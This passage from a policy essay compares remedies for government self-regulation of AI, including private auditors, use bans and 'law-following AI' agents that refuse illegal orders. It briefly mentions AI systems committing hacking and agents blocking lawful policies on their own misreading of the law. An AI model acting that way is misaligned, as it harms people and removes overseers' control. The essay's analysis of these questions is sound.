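Ball proposes a voluntary version for developers of the most advanced AI. A developer that submitted to a government-authorized private body and met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. Ball wants several private bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the weakest standard. He would regulate whole companies instead of individual models because models change almost weekly.

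Both plans address regulatory dependence, since private firms can pay more for scarce experts and change their methods faster than an agency can change its rules. But Ball's plan covers companies that develop AI, not agencies that use it. His incentive would also have little effect on a government because governments already have considerable legal protection from lawsuits for damages.

Wilf-Townsend also argues that private auditors would be less exposed to political pressure. A president can't directly fire them, and they could give the public a second opinion on decisions like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. The order imposing those controls was sent on a Friday evening and, by the company's account, did not explain the security concern in detail. Wilf-Townsend would leave national security reviews with the government but have independent experts do most of the routine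 testing.

American states have started to try private oversight of AI. In July 2026, Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits of the safety practices of leading AI developers. Connecticut created a pilot program in which state-approved private organizations assess AI systems. Both measures are too new to show whether private oversight makes AI safer.

Earlier evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and monitored them more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

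A private regulator also can't be fully independent of a government with a stake in AI, because the government writes its license. The government could exempt its own agencies, set easy targets for products it needs, or refuse to renew the license of a regulator that criticized an important supplier. Long licenses and a formal process for ending them would make this harder, but they would also protect an incompetent regulator. Wilf-Townsend accepts that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, since the public needs some control over whoever regulates AI.

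The Gujarat study suggests that if a government required its agencies to use private auditors, the agencies should not choose or pay them. A legislature could instead pay the auditors from a common fund and assign them by lottery. This would apply the study's remedy to a government that regulates itself, but the legislature would still have to want honest reports.

### Limits on what the government may do

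All of these remedies assume that the government should regulate AI and that someone should check the government's conduct. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects the first assumption in *Misalignment by design*. It argues that the AI debate overlooks the greater danger of government "becoming more powerful through AI".

It argues that AI makes it much cheaper to collect information, monitor people, classify them and predict their behavior. A government that once lacked the means to interfere with millions of people therefore gains them and comes under political pressure to use them. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI offers some historical support, arguing that technology has partly driven the growth of presidential power under both parties and that computing made the modern administrative state possible.

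Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also warns about a government that is "a partner, funder, regulator, and customer simultaneously". The warning appears in *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create “Misalignment by Design”*, the announcement that accompanied his report *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026). The report's subtitle calls plans to control AI "progressive tools to control society".

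The institute would rely on general laws against fraud, negligence and coercion instead of creating AI regulators. There would then be no AI regulator to favor the government's AI suppliers, so the plan would reduce one form of customer interest. But it would do much less about the danger the institute considers greatest. A police force can buy facial recognition whether or not an AI regulator exists, and the Pentagon used its contracts, not its regulatory powers, to demand Claude without restrictions.

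Europe, Canada and the United States have rules for government AI, so the claim that the debate overlooks it is also too broad. The claim is much more accurate for military and intelligence systems, which most of those rules exclude.

A more direct approach is to ban particular government uses. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. Such a ban leaves officials less to interpret when they regulate themselves. It also reduces the city's interest as a customer, because the city has no need to protect a product it can't use. But a legislature can repeal its own ban when the government most wants the tool. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again for many violent crimes in 2022, after crime rose.

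### AI that refuses illegal orders

A government usually needs many people to carry out an illegal policy, and some may refuse. If AI agents replace those people, this check on the government may disappear. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter made this argument in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warned about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their users even when an order is illegal. They proposed that developers build agents to follow the law and refuse such orders, and argued that this matters most for agents with government power.

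Replacing officials with AI could weaken or strengthen the check they provide against illegal orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an illegal program needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. There is then an 88% chance that at least one will. If 20 copies of the same AI model do the work instead, and all respond alike with the same 10% chance, the overall chance falls to 10%. But a model that refused 99% of illegal orders would be a stronger check than the officials, so the effect depends on how well developers can build models that refuse such orders.

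Developers can't yet reliably make AI systems refuse illegal orders. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed suggest that these systems still have difficulty avoiding illegal acts even when no official demands them. A government could also require its supplier to remove the refusals, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic's two limits. Legislation could forbid that, but someone would have to enforce it against the government.

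It is also unclear whose interpretation of the law an AI agent should follow. In February 2025, Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal interpretations as controlling. An agent bound by those interpretations would refuse very little that the president wanted. An agent that relied on its own reading might block a lawful policy because it misunderstood a statute, and voters could not remove the agent. As a compromise, the agent could pause and notify an inspector or a court when the law was unclear, though this would require an inspector whom the president couldn't simply replace.

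In the Robodebt case, an AI agent that saw both the 2014 legal warning and the later opinion supporting income averaging might have stopped and asked for a ruling. If it had seen only the later opinion, it would probably have kept sending out debt notices.

Even an agent that always obeyed the law would not prevent harmful uses that the law allows. Such an agent would have been compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", whereas Anthropic's two limits went further than the law. The remedy partly addresses self-regulation by making it harder for officials to ignore the rules they have written, but it doesn't stop them from writing weak ones.

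The table shows which mechanisms each remedy could weaken if it worked as intended.

| Remedy | Self-regulation by government | Customer interest | Regulatory dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Yes | Partly | No |
| Dossiers and audits that courts can check | Yes | No | Partly |
| State lawsuits against companies | No | Yes | No |
| Legislature's own auditors | Partly | No | No |
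| Licensed private regulators | Only if they cover agencies | Partly | Yes |
| Bans on particular government uses | Yes | Partly | No |
| Law-following AI | Partly | No | No |
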